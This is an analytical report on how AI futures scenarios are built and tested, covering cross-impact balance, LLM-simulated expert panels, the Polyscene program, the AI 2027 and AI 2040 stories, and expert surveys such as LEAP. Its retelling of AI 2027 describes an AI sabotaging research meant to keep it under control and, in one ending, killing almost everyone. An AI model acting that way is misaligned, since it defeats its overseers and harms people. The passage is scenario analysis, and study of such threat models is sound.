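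The Government Office for Science created the first British set with a method similar to CFG's, but with fewer drivers. It discarded 19 of its 32 combinations, or 59%, the same share that CFG's four rules remove. Because only 13 combinations remained, compared with CFG's 210, experts could look at each one and vote. Using more drivers allows the analysis to include more events, but it also leaves far more combinations to merge or discard by judgement.

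The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) shows what happened after the vote by scoring each factor in its five scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Factor | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
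| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The 32 combinations consisted only of extremes, but each of these scenarios has at least one score in between. The "Wild West" has four, including a capability score of 3, which is halfway between the extremes. The writers evidently softened the combinations as they turned them into stories. This probably made the stories more believable, but it also meant nobody screened the exact futures the office published.

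Global cooperation never scores above 3, probably because the office left out largely favourable futures. A government could not use this set to learn how a binding agreement between the United States and China would affect its plans. The 2026 set goes further with *Augmented Growth*, in which allies agree on international safety standards, although compliance remains difficult to check.

Six factors give 64 combinations if each has only two extremes, and 15,625 on the five-point scale. The Government Office for Science says it used the same method again in 2026 and that many of the themes carried over, but it reports no new count of combinations and no new vote. The new scenarios look more like a revision of the old ones than the result of a fresh search.

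The British and CFG teams disagree about whether job loss should be a separate driver. CFG dropped it because it thought job loss largely follows from how autonomous AI is. The British office included it in 2026, and two of its scenarios show why that can matter. In both *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In the first, people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in the second, AI displaces a large share of office workers. If job loss followed from capability, these would be more or less the same scenario.

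They also differ on whether rivalry needs rapid progress. CFG excluded an arms race without automated AI research. In the British *Open Frontier*, AI never fully automates research, but a geopolitical conflict still disrupts supply chains. The definitions aren't identical, since CFG's arms race requires enormous government projects, but readers of one set would still get a different idea of which futures are possible than readers of the other. Which combinations a team considers implausible depends partly on what it believes about politics.

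### Weighing influences against one another

Morphological analysis treats a pair of outcomes as either compatible or incompatible, but many pairs are only unlikely to occur together. For example, a collapse in AI investment makes fast progress harder but not impossible. Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, allows for this by scoring, usually from −3 to +3, how strongly each state of a driver favours or hinders each state of the other drivers.

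Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is:

support for state *l* of driver *j* = Σ C(*zᵢ* → *l*), summed over every other driver *i*

Here *zᵢ* is the state of driver *i* in the combination under test, and C is the score for that state's influence on state *l*. A combination is consistent if, for every driver, the chosen state has at least as much support as any alternative.

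Suppose the hypothetical government uses three drivers: whether AI progress is fast or slow, whether investment holds or collapses, and whether the United States and China agree to limit training. Its experts provide the scores below, which are invented for this example. Each row shows how one state of a driver influences the states of the other two drivers.

| Influence of | Fast progress | Slow progress | Investment holds | Investment collapses | Limits agreed | No limits |
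|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | – | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Slow progress | – | – | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Investment holds | +2 | −2 | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| Investment collapses | −2 | +2 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| Limits agreed | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | – | – |
| No limits | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | – | – |

The combination of fast progress, healthy investment and no limits is consistent because each of the three states scores higher than its alternative. Fast progress gets +2 from healthy investment and +1 from the absence of limits, for a total of 3, against −3 for slow progress. Healthy investment also totals 3, against −3 for a collapse. The absence of limits gets −1 from fast progress, which alarms governments, and +2 from healthy investment, which gives companies money to lobby against limits. Its total is 1, against −1 for an agreement.

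The only other one of the eight possible combinations that passes is slow progress, an investment collapse and no limits. A morphological analysis would probably have kept all eight, since no pair of states is strictly impossible.

The result can depend on a single score. Suppose the experts decide that fast progress would frighten governments more than they first thought, and change its influence from +1 for limits and −1 against to +2 and −2. Agreement and no agreement now tie at zero when progress is fast and investment holds, so both versions are consistent. If the experts change the scores to +3 and −3, only the version with an agreement is consistent. A two-point disagreement between panels about this one influence would therefore determine whether event C appears in no scenario or in every fast-progress scenario.

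Cross-impact balance also tends to discard shocks. In the example, it rejects fast progress combined with an investment collapse as inconsistent, because money drives progress. But a crash during rapid progress, which was also missing from the summaries of the British scenarios, could last a year or two and bankrupt many companies before the system settled. Ross and Ross acknowledge that the method identifies states in which a system comes to rest and does not explicitly model sudden breaks. A consistent combination sustains itself but is not necessarily likely, and an inconsistent one may still occur while the system is moving to another state.

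### Language models in place of the panel

The three-driver example needs 24 scores. Ross and Ross used 15 drivers with three states each, which make more than 14 million combinations and require 1,890 scores. A human panel would need great patience to give that many scores, so Ross and Ross had a single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts.

The simulated experts discussed Germany's energy transition to 2050, covering policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context. Their instructions were to argue, record dissent and then agree on an answer. They chose the drivers, defined the states and gave each score a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

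A separate program then ran 10,000 simulations. Each run varied the scores, with larger changes where the panel was less confident, and moved forward from 2025 in five-year steps. The program also added random disturbances, so a driver could switch from one state to another when the two were nearly tied. It produced a large collection of pathways and the share of runs that reached each outcome.

Next, the language model played ten stakeholders, such as industry, trade unions and environmental groups, who compared four pathways and chose one. Ross and Ross had told this second panel to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050, and to pick another only if it could justify an exception. The panel chose a pathway that reaches net zero. The instruction is reasonable for studying a target Germany has already adopted, but because of it, the choice is little evidence of which future the simulated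 stakeholders would otherwise have found most useful.

Ross and Ross say that their approach can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months. They kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words so that others can check every decision, a record few human workshops leave. The approach also makes it easy to try a different panel and see which events appear or disappear.

All five experts are the same model, which is a weakness. If the model fails to generate a possibility, such as that insurers might stop covering ships near Taiwan, a debate among five personas won't add it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different careers. Ross and Ross present the work as a proof of concept and do not compare the simulated panel with a human one on the same question. They caution that the results depend on how they set up the panel, and that a combination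 can pass the consistency test and still make a poor story.

### Every ending within reach

Standard cross-impact balance produces an end state, and someone still has to work out which events led to it. Polyscene, a program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, produces a sequence of events for each ending. It contains no language model. An analyst writes down which actions each actor can take, what must be true before each action, and what each actor wants. The analyst also chooses the drivers and the maximum number of events in a story.

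Polyscene then searches every permitted sequence within the budget. It rejects stories in which an actor does something that serves none of its aims and responds to no one, or in which the events are unconnected. It also rejects stories that leave the user's main concern unchanged or end as the user already expected. It keeps only one story for each ending.

Polyscene doesn't rank the endings by likelihood. It gives every event the same penalty, so a familiar ending has no advantage over a strange one that takes the same number of events. An earlier IBM system for generating scenarios gave likelier steps smaller penalties and looked for the plans with the smallest total, so it favoured likely futures.

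Abdelwahed and colleagues tried it on wars among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of war and peace. The program started from 1 January 2021 and took the relations between the countries largely from the previous week's news. With a budget of five events, it produced eight narratives. Five pairs were at war in at least one of them: Iran and Israel, Iran and the United States, Iran and Ukraine, Russia and the United States, and Russia and Ukraine.

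By 1 January 2026, three of the 15 pairs had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Polyscene's set included all three wars, along with two that did not happen, between Iran and Ukraine and between Russia and the United States.

Polyscene did better than a random guess, but perhaps not much better than someone who follows the news would have done. Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But the starting data already described seven pairs as tense or hostile, including the three that went to war. Picking five of those seven at random would include all three wars about 29% of the time.

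The researchers also built the model after the wars had begun. They used data from before 2021 to set the starting relations, but they already knew what had happened when they decided which actions to include and what should lead to what. They describe the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test.

Some of the stories predict the right outcome through a doubtful sequence of events. In the one that ends with war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support, although the model starts with Iran hostile to Ukraine. Preparing for the war would still have helped a planner, but watching for the appeal to Iran as a warning sign would not, because the appeal never happened.

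The set also lacks two of the three overlaps between the wars. It has a narrative in which Iran is at war with both Israel and the United States, but none in which either of those wars coincides with the war between Russia and Ukraine, as both did in reality. A budget of five events is too small to include these overlaps. Raising it to seven increases the number of endings from eight to 11, and one of the new endings combines the war in Ukraine with a war between Iran and the United States.

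A second trial, on shipping, modelled the Suez Canal. The model included the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea, which began in December 2023, but not what followed in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin stopped work at European plants because parts and materials were late. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, and no story reached that point even with a slightly larger budget of seven events.

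So the budget also filters events. It favours those that take few steps, regardless of how probable they are, and the number of steps depends on how the analyst divided up the event. If the analyst had written "deliveries are late for a month" as one event instead of several, the factories might have stopped.

The Panama Canal example shows an even simpler limit. After a drought reduced traffic through the canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some of its cargo across Panama by rail. The model did not include a railway, so it could not have produced this outcome with any budget. It instead routed the ships through the Strait of Magellan, with a blockage rather than a drought as the cause.

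For wars, the researchers started from a standard list of the ways countries interact, which they turned into 65 types of action. They had no such list for supply chains, so they assembled 17 types of action from five sources and decided for themselves what each one required and what it changed. A government that wanted to use Polyscene for AI would probably have no standard list either. To get a story about the theft of a leading model, someone would first have to write theft into the program as an action and decide who can attempt it and what the thieves can do afterwards.

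The program would then return every ending it could reach, with no indication of which to keep. Even six countries and five events produced eight stories, more than most scenario sets contain.

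## Building one story from the likeliest next event

Writers can avoid choosing among many finished stories by building only one. They start from the present, decide what is most likely to happen next, write it down and carry on from there. Statisticians call the most probable value the mode, so a story built this way is a modal path. The best-known one about AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

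### How AI 2027 took shape

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe writing their story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the story and started again. They drew on extrapolated trends, comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game.

Eli Lifland, one of the writers, retells the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). AI speeds up AI research through 2026. In early 2027 a fictional American company is close to automating all of its coding, and China steals its leading model. Over the next year, automated research produces AI that far exceeds the best humans at every mental task. Staff find evidence that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and someone leaks it to the *New York Times*. A committee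 of officials and company people then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and by 2030 the AI has killed almost everyone. In the other they slow down, and the American AI turns out to share its makers' goals.

The writers finished the race ending first, by repeatedly choosing the most likely next step, and say they had not aimed for any particular outcome. They added the second ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same premises. Lifland adds that a single ending might have made the team look more confident than it was.

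### What gets in and what stays out

The rule favours trends that continue and reactions that earlier events make likely. For example, the hypothetical government gave the theft of a leading model (F) only a 20% chance by 2030, so a writer starting from that figure would leave it out. But in *AI 2027*, earlier events make the theft likely, because China is well behind and the model has become valuable enough to steal.

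This method is much worse at capturing shocks from outside the story. Lifland illustrates the problem to AXRP with an event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the likelier option every month will never include it, even though the chance of it happening at least once in five years is 84% (1 − 0.97⁶⁰).

Whether the event enters the story therefore depends on the length of the steps. It has a 9% chance in a three-month step and passes 50% only in a step of about two years. A writer who goes month by month leaves it out, and one who asks what will happen by 2030 puts it in, even though they agree about how likely it is.

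Of the government's six events, only the automation of AI research (A), at 60%, is more likely than not, so the rule gives a modal story that includes A and none of the other five. If the events are independent, that story is the likeliest of the 64 possible combinations, with a probability of 27%, but there is a 55% chance that at least one of the five omitted events will happen.

Lifland says the team knew about this problem and tried to keep the story from becoming too normal, but never settled on an exact rule. He thinks they probably didn't go far enough: "Maybe we should have sampled more crazy things happening." Sampling means drawing some events at random according to their probabilities. The story would then contain about as many surprises as the real world, though almost certainly not the same ones. The drawback, in his view, is that critics can call each surprise absurd.

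The AI Futures Project has named other gaps in *AI 2027*. In October 2025 it published a post on how the head of an AI company could quietly seize power, and noted that this "didn't quite happen" in the scenario. Lifland also told AXRP that he had not thought much about futures with many competing AIs. Slower progress after the automation of coding seems plausible to him, but he finds it harder to analyse. He also finds it less pressing because people would have time to deal with it later, which is a reason unrelated to its likelihood.

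### Why the likeliest steps can make an unlikely story

Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it. The whole story then has a 0.7⁵, or 17%, chance of happening. If each step's chance stays at 70% however the earlier steps turn out, there is a 36% chance that exactly one step goes the other way, about twice the chance that none does. The original story is still the best single guess, because any particular path with one step changed has only a 7% chance.

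Real stories contain many more than five steps, and some steps have a probability far below 70%. The *AI 2027* team forced itself to predict what goals the AI would have, and Lifland recalls giving the chosen answer perhaps 10% or 20%. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, though he says many of his co-writers were close to 50% at the time. The high-level points were meant to be the most likely ones, but the story also needed details.

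A writer who always picks the most likely event at each step can also miss the most likely sequence of events. In the invented example below, AI progress is either fast or slow, and governments then respond. After fast progress, they might race one another (probability 0.4), regulate heavily (0.3) or take over the AI companies (0.3). After slow progress, they will almost certainly do little.

| First step | Likeliest second step | Probability of the whole path |
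|---|---|---|
| Fast progress (0.55) | Governments race (0.4) | 0.22 |
| Slow progress (0.45) | Governments do little (0.9) | 0.405 |

Someone writing step by step chooses fast progress and then a race, and ends up with a story about half as likely as the one they rejected at the start. To avoid this, they would have to compare whole paths, and a story with ten steps and two options at each step has 1,024 possible paths. Scrapping a draft and starting again, as the *AI 2027* team did, gives writers a chance to notice the mistake.

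The likeliest path can also mislead. In the table, it goes through slow progress even though fast progress is more likely overall, only because the futures with fast progress are split among three paths. A planner who wants to know how fast AI will advance should use the 55% probability of fast progress rather than either path.

### The year in the title

Dates raise a similar problem, because the likeliest year for an event can be well before the year by which it will probably have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and smaller chances in every later year. The mode, or likeliest year, is 2027, but there is a 75% chance that superhuman AI doesn't arrive that year. The median, when the cumulative chance reaches 50%, falls in 2029.

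In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer, and his colleagues added a note to the scenario "to prevent misunderstandings". They explained that when they published, 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI, and their medians were somewhat later. Lifland said in his interview that his own median was around 2031, and that Kokotajlo's was 2027 when work began and 2028 by publication.

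The team made few changes to the story in response to these estimates. The detailed forecasts of timing came late in the project, and Lifland says that shifting the story's events by a year or two would have taken a great deal of rewriting.

Many readers took the year in the title as the prediction. Lifland told AXRP that people focused on the date more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn it was not the team's median estimate. He still thinks many readers moved in the right direction, towards believing that the events described could happen quickly. He may well be right, but a government deciding when its preparations must be ready needs to know the chance for each year, which a title with a single year can't provide.

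Placing each milestone at its median date would not solve the problem. Lifland's median was 2032 for the full automation of coding and about 2035 for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Those dates are about three years apart, but his median for the gap was only 1.25 years. Both date estimates have long tails of late dates, so subtracting one median from the other doesn't give the median gap. A story that used his two median dates would show the change happening at less than half the speed he expected.

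### AI 2040: events chosen because the writers want them

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published the prescriptive scenario it had announced, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write in the launch post that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

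The project calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but it presents the plan's effects as predictions. The writers therefore used two rules for choosing events. They included the deal because they recommend it, and its consequences because they think those would follow.

Multiplying the probabilities together is less informative for a story like this. If the deal had a 7% chance, like the US–China agreement (C) on the government's list, and the consequences then had a 17% chance of unfolding as written, the whole story would have a probability of about 1%. That is no reason to reject the plan, because someone deciding whether to support it would want to know how good its results are likely to be if it is adopted, compared with those of other plans. *AI 2040* contrasts Plan A with four alternatives.

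Csaba Tóth, a reader who commented under the launch post, praised its detail but objected that it left out a future in which the American government simply takes over the AI companies. He thought politicians would have strong motives to do it. His objection would be about probability if the work were a single story built from the likeliest next events, but because it compares plans, the objection is also about whether that comparison is complete.

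Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* mostly forecast what governments would do and relied on wishful thinking about the technical problem of aligning AI, whereas the new scenario would do the reverse. Lifland agreed with this description and added that the earlier ending only barely works out, while the new one is meant to show what would give a very high chance of success.

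### What happened to "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo had used the method before in "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI that he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He discussed the results in an Asterisk interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

| Development in the story | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
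| Training runs cost over $100 million and revenue covers them | 2023 | Happened as predicted |
| The US and China fight over chip restrictions | 2024 | Happened in 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases | 2024 | It got worse, and new chip factories were late |
| Running models for longer matters more than making them bigger | 2025 | Largely happened as predicted |
| AI agents emerge from training on games such as Diplomacy | 2025 | Agents came, but from training on maths, coding and web research |
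| AI assistants come of age | 2026 | Happened as predicted |
| Political groups split into separate technology systems | 2026 | Did not happen |

The technical predictions did best. Kokotajlo says he kept asking what the obvious next step would be with existing technology. A model that predicts text can become a chatbot, a chatbot can write notes to itself to reach better answers, and several such models can check one another's work. He admits to some luck with the exact years.

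Kokotajlo's predictions about politics were less accurate. He expected much more AI propaganda than he thinks there has been, although he is very unsure of its true effect because the people who run bot farms or have the data to track their influence don't publish what they know. In 2021, many technology companies seemed to lean left in what they removed from their sites. He extended that trend and added a backlash in which conservatives built their own internet. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and other companies became more neutral or changed sides. A story built from likely next steps tends to leave out events like Musk's purchase, which depended on one person's decision.

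The essay's success is evidence for the method, but it is also why people remember the essay. *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" and says that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he wrote it. Scenarios from 2021 that failed have received less attention, so nobody knows how often a careful writer using this method does as well.

### How AI 2027 has held up

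*AI 2027* can be checked against about 20 months of events. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, found that the predictions for mid-2025 were coming true about a month late. The project's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), was less favorable and estimated quantitative progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%.

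The team also uses the pace to adjust its forecasts. *AI 2027* came out a quarter of the way through 2025 and has coding automated at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 75% of the story's pace, this takes 1.75 ÷ 0.75 = 2.33 years, which moves the date to mid-2027. At 60%, the date would be early 2028. The calculation assumes that the events in the story still happen, only more slowly.

That assumption holds for some events and not for others. In August the team judged the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate, and the predicted Chinese lag of six months was close to the measured seven. The section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", looked wrong, because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects or made a huge push for computing power. It may still do so, in which case the scenario got only the timing wrong, or it may never do so. The scenario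 was also too optimistic about security, since the team doubts that the leading companies can yet keep out the attackers they were supposed to withstand by then. Its largest measured error was in how much the public would care about AI, although the team suspects that it chose a poor survey to measure this.

*AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside scorecard from April 2026, rated 14 of 53 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51% of all the predictions, or 61% of the testable ones. The scorecard has no label for a failed prediction, so an event that never happens could stay "behind" or "emerging" for a long time.

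Scorecards like these also cannot lower a scenario's score for events it never mentioned. The United States and Iran were at war within a year of publication, but Lifland's summary of the plot includes no such war. Forecasters interested in AI might reasonably leave it out, but a ministry worried about energy prices or shipping would need to include it, and could not learn of the omission from a list of 53 predictions.

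The forecast changed again in November 2026. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that progress there was about twice its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone speeds up progress about 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect an AI researcher better than the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

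Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The model's predecessor, published with *AI 2027*, had been closer. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than that predecessor had, partly because it predicted less help from AI along the way. FutureSearch, which co-wrote the original timing forecast and had given the latest dates, noted that the others had moved towards its date of 2032. Those others have since moved back towards 2027.

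On this measure, the story has done better than the later, more elaborate model. The measure comes from one company, however, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Being five months ahead on research speed also doesn't make the prediction about China any more accurate. The plot's most consequential events, from the theft to the vote, are not due until 2027 or later.

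### The case for one detailed path, and against it

Kokotajlo concedes that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, and he sees writing one as a complement to ordinary forecasting. He thinks the main advantage is that writing out the details can change a forecaster's mind. The forecaster may find that a possibility that sounded crazy consists of sensible steps, or that one that sounded sensible has plot holes nobody can fix.

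For the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, for example, the team spent some time trying to write a version in which the world slowed down for long enough to solve alignment with a comfortable margin, but could not find political events that seemed realistic. The attempt exposed an assumption that is easy to miss in a phrase such as "we should slow down", namely that realistic political events could lead to a long enough slowdown. It does less to show that such a slowdown is impossible, since other writers might have found a way.

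Writing a story can also lead forecasters to questions nobody has asked, which they could miss if they started from a list. Kokotajlo told Asterisk that he wondered how chatbots would talk about their own feelings, and how companies would train them to answer, only because he had reached that part of the 2021 story.

Detail also makes disagreements easier to settle. Two people who argue about whether progress will be "fast" may mean different things by the word, but they can point to the month in a story where they think it goes wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped that others would respond with their own scenarios and offered thousands of dollars in prizes, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. *AI 2027* has therefore had more attention than any rival scenario, and its vivid detail may make its events seem more likely than they are.

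A more basic weakness for testing plans is that a single story leaves out many possible events. A government that used only *AI 2027* would have to think hard about the theft of a leading model, but Lifland's summary of the plot contains no halt in Taiwan's chip exports, no collapse in AI investment and no attack on a power grid. The second ending helps less than it might because it splits from the first only at the vote in 2027. By then the shared story already includes the theft, the rapid automation of research and an AI working against its makers, so neither ending would test a plan for a world in which progress stalls before 2027.

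## What expert surveys and opinion polls can contribute

A single story depends on what a few writers find likely, whereas a survey can reach hundreds of people with different training. It can give planners new events to consider, probabilities for events already on their list, and areas where people disagree. Published results tend to lead with the probabilities, but the disagreement may be more useful for choosing events, because people who expect different futures have already begun to describe different scenarios.

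### Getting events from respondents

Surveys produce new events mainly when respondents can write their own answers. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, reports that it turned free-text answers from one round of its expert panel into questions for the next. A panelist could therefore add an event that the organisers had overlooked.

The reasons people give for their forecasts can help in the same way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median expert said 62%. A planner would learn more from the causes the forecasters mentioned, most often cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

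The hypothetical government's list includes an AI-aided attack on a power grid (D), but not a blackout caused by a mistake in an AI system that helps run the grid. Backup generators would help in both cases, while better defences against hackers would help only in the first. Such a blackout therefore belongs on the list as a seventh candidate.

Expert lists are often less specific than this. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* lists ten priority risks and ten priority benefits, with contributions from an expert group that began with 131 benefits, risks and solutions. The risks include sophisticated cyberattacks, concentration of power and incidents in critical systems. A team can use such a list to check its own for gaps, but to turn a theme like "concentration of power" into an event, it still has to decide who gains the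 power, how and when.

### Probabilities that move with the wording

The best-known survey of AI researchers is now mostly of historical interest. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In a survey a year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

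The 69-year gap between the two dates is hard to explain. Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that beats people at all of them should be able to do every job, and deployment seems unlikely to take another 69 years. Part of the gap probably comes from asking about "tasks" in one question and "occupations" in the other. Sarma and colleagues also note that, even with a single definition, a question's framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

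Wording can matter far more when the event is unlikely. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they had to give a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they had to give odds and saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. A team that screens events by likelihood could keep or discard extinction depending on how the question was asked.

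A government planning to 2030 needs to know the chance that an event happens by then. A median forecast of 2047 is little help, because two panels with that median could differ by a factor of ten on the chance of the event by 2030.

A newer survey, from December 2024, covered more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. It adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. A scenario team relying on this estimate would have had little reason to include such a breakthrough in a set of scenarios about 2030.

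### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

One-off surveys go out of date quickly, so the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel that answers new questions every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, has 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. About 60 forecasters with a record of accuracy also take part, as do 1,400 members of the public.

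One question in the first round, in summer 2025, described three levels AI might reach by the end of 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used three scenarios with the same names and much the same content, and summarises them roughly as follows.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers |
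| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI does years of research in months or even days |
| Robots | They can unload a dishwasher in some homes | They do the dishes as fast as people | They can help in any home or factory |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it. A capability counts only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as a human professional. In the first results, experts on average gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

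In later rounds, respondents forecast other quantities under both the slow and rapid scenarios for AI progress. The latest published round ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and covered possible benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. But forecasts of life satisfaction barely differ between the two scenarios, and mostly stay close to 5.5 on a ten-point scale until 2040.

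A scenario writer can use such answers to decide which details to vary. If the experts are right, deaths from these diseases should differ between a slow and a rapid scenario, while life satisfaction can stay the same in both.

The panel's recent record on AI capabilities is a reason for caution, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate. METR measured 3.1 hours before that survey round closed in May. Todd, a panel member, found the same pattern on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. He forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September.

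Most forecasters were right, however, not to expect AI to have had large effects on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. A planner could reasonably bring forward the panel's dates for new capabilities but not its dates for economic effects.

### What "23% rapid" means

The institute first presented the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress. Critics noticed that the panelists had instead predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI's progress.

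Two imaginary panelists, Anna and Ben, can both answer 23% while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. Anna gives it no chance because she is certain that progress will be moderate, but she expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will.

Ben's answer also depends on how the institute scores him. It uses squared error, so his best answer is the average of the outcomes he expects, 23%. If it used absolute error, his best answer would be the median, 0%. Few people will work this out in the middle of a long survey, and one forecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question.

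A scenario set based on Anna's view would include one future in which AI is impressive enough for people to argue about the label, while a set based on Ben's would include two clearly different futures. Readers can't tell from the published average whether the panel's views are more like Anna's or Ben's.

The institute asked the question this way so that it could check the forecasts and reward accuracy. In 2030, people may still disagree about whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can count votes. It also wanted to separate a stubborn panelist's own view from what that panelist expects others to think. One author added that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

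These are good reasons for including a question that can be scored, but a share of votes is still not a probability. The institute accepted the correction and changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. One critic suggested asking separately for each panelist's own probability and for the panel's likely verdict. That would have taken the panelists a few more minutes and removed the ambiguity.

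The critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Panelists had no option below "slow", so anyone who expected AI to stall would still have to choose it as the best match. Some readers in 2025 thought the slow scenario required a lot of progress, since it included household robots and AI that could do half of all day-long freelance software jobs. They suspected that calling this "slow" would raise people's expectations.

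One author agreed that reports of the results should mention the "best match" wording, but defended the three options as a compromise, saying a longer list would have tired people and made their answers worse. He added that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Another defender of the survey argued that experts would have put more than 28% on slow progress if they had found that scenario so demanding. This argument is weak because a biased question could also have produced the 28%.

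The objection now seems weaker for software than for robots. METR's February 2026 result for 12-hour software tasks suggests that the software part of the slow scenario was not too ambitious, although METR's tasks differ from freelance jobs. A planner who used the three scenarios now would need to rewrite "slow", because even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, it might exceed the scenario's description of software while falling short of its description of robots.

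### Turning a split into scenarios

Suppose half of an expert panel gives the theft of a leading model (F) a 5% chance and the other half gives it 65%. The mean is 35%, an estimate that nobody on the panel gave. Someone who saw only the mean would conclude that the experts were unsure whether the theft would happen, when they are actually split into two groups with fairly definite and incompatible views.

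The earlier score for impact and uncertainty can't detect this, because it uses only the mean probability, P. But its variance term can be split in two:

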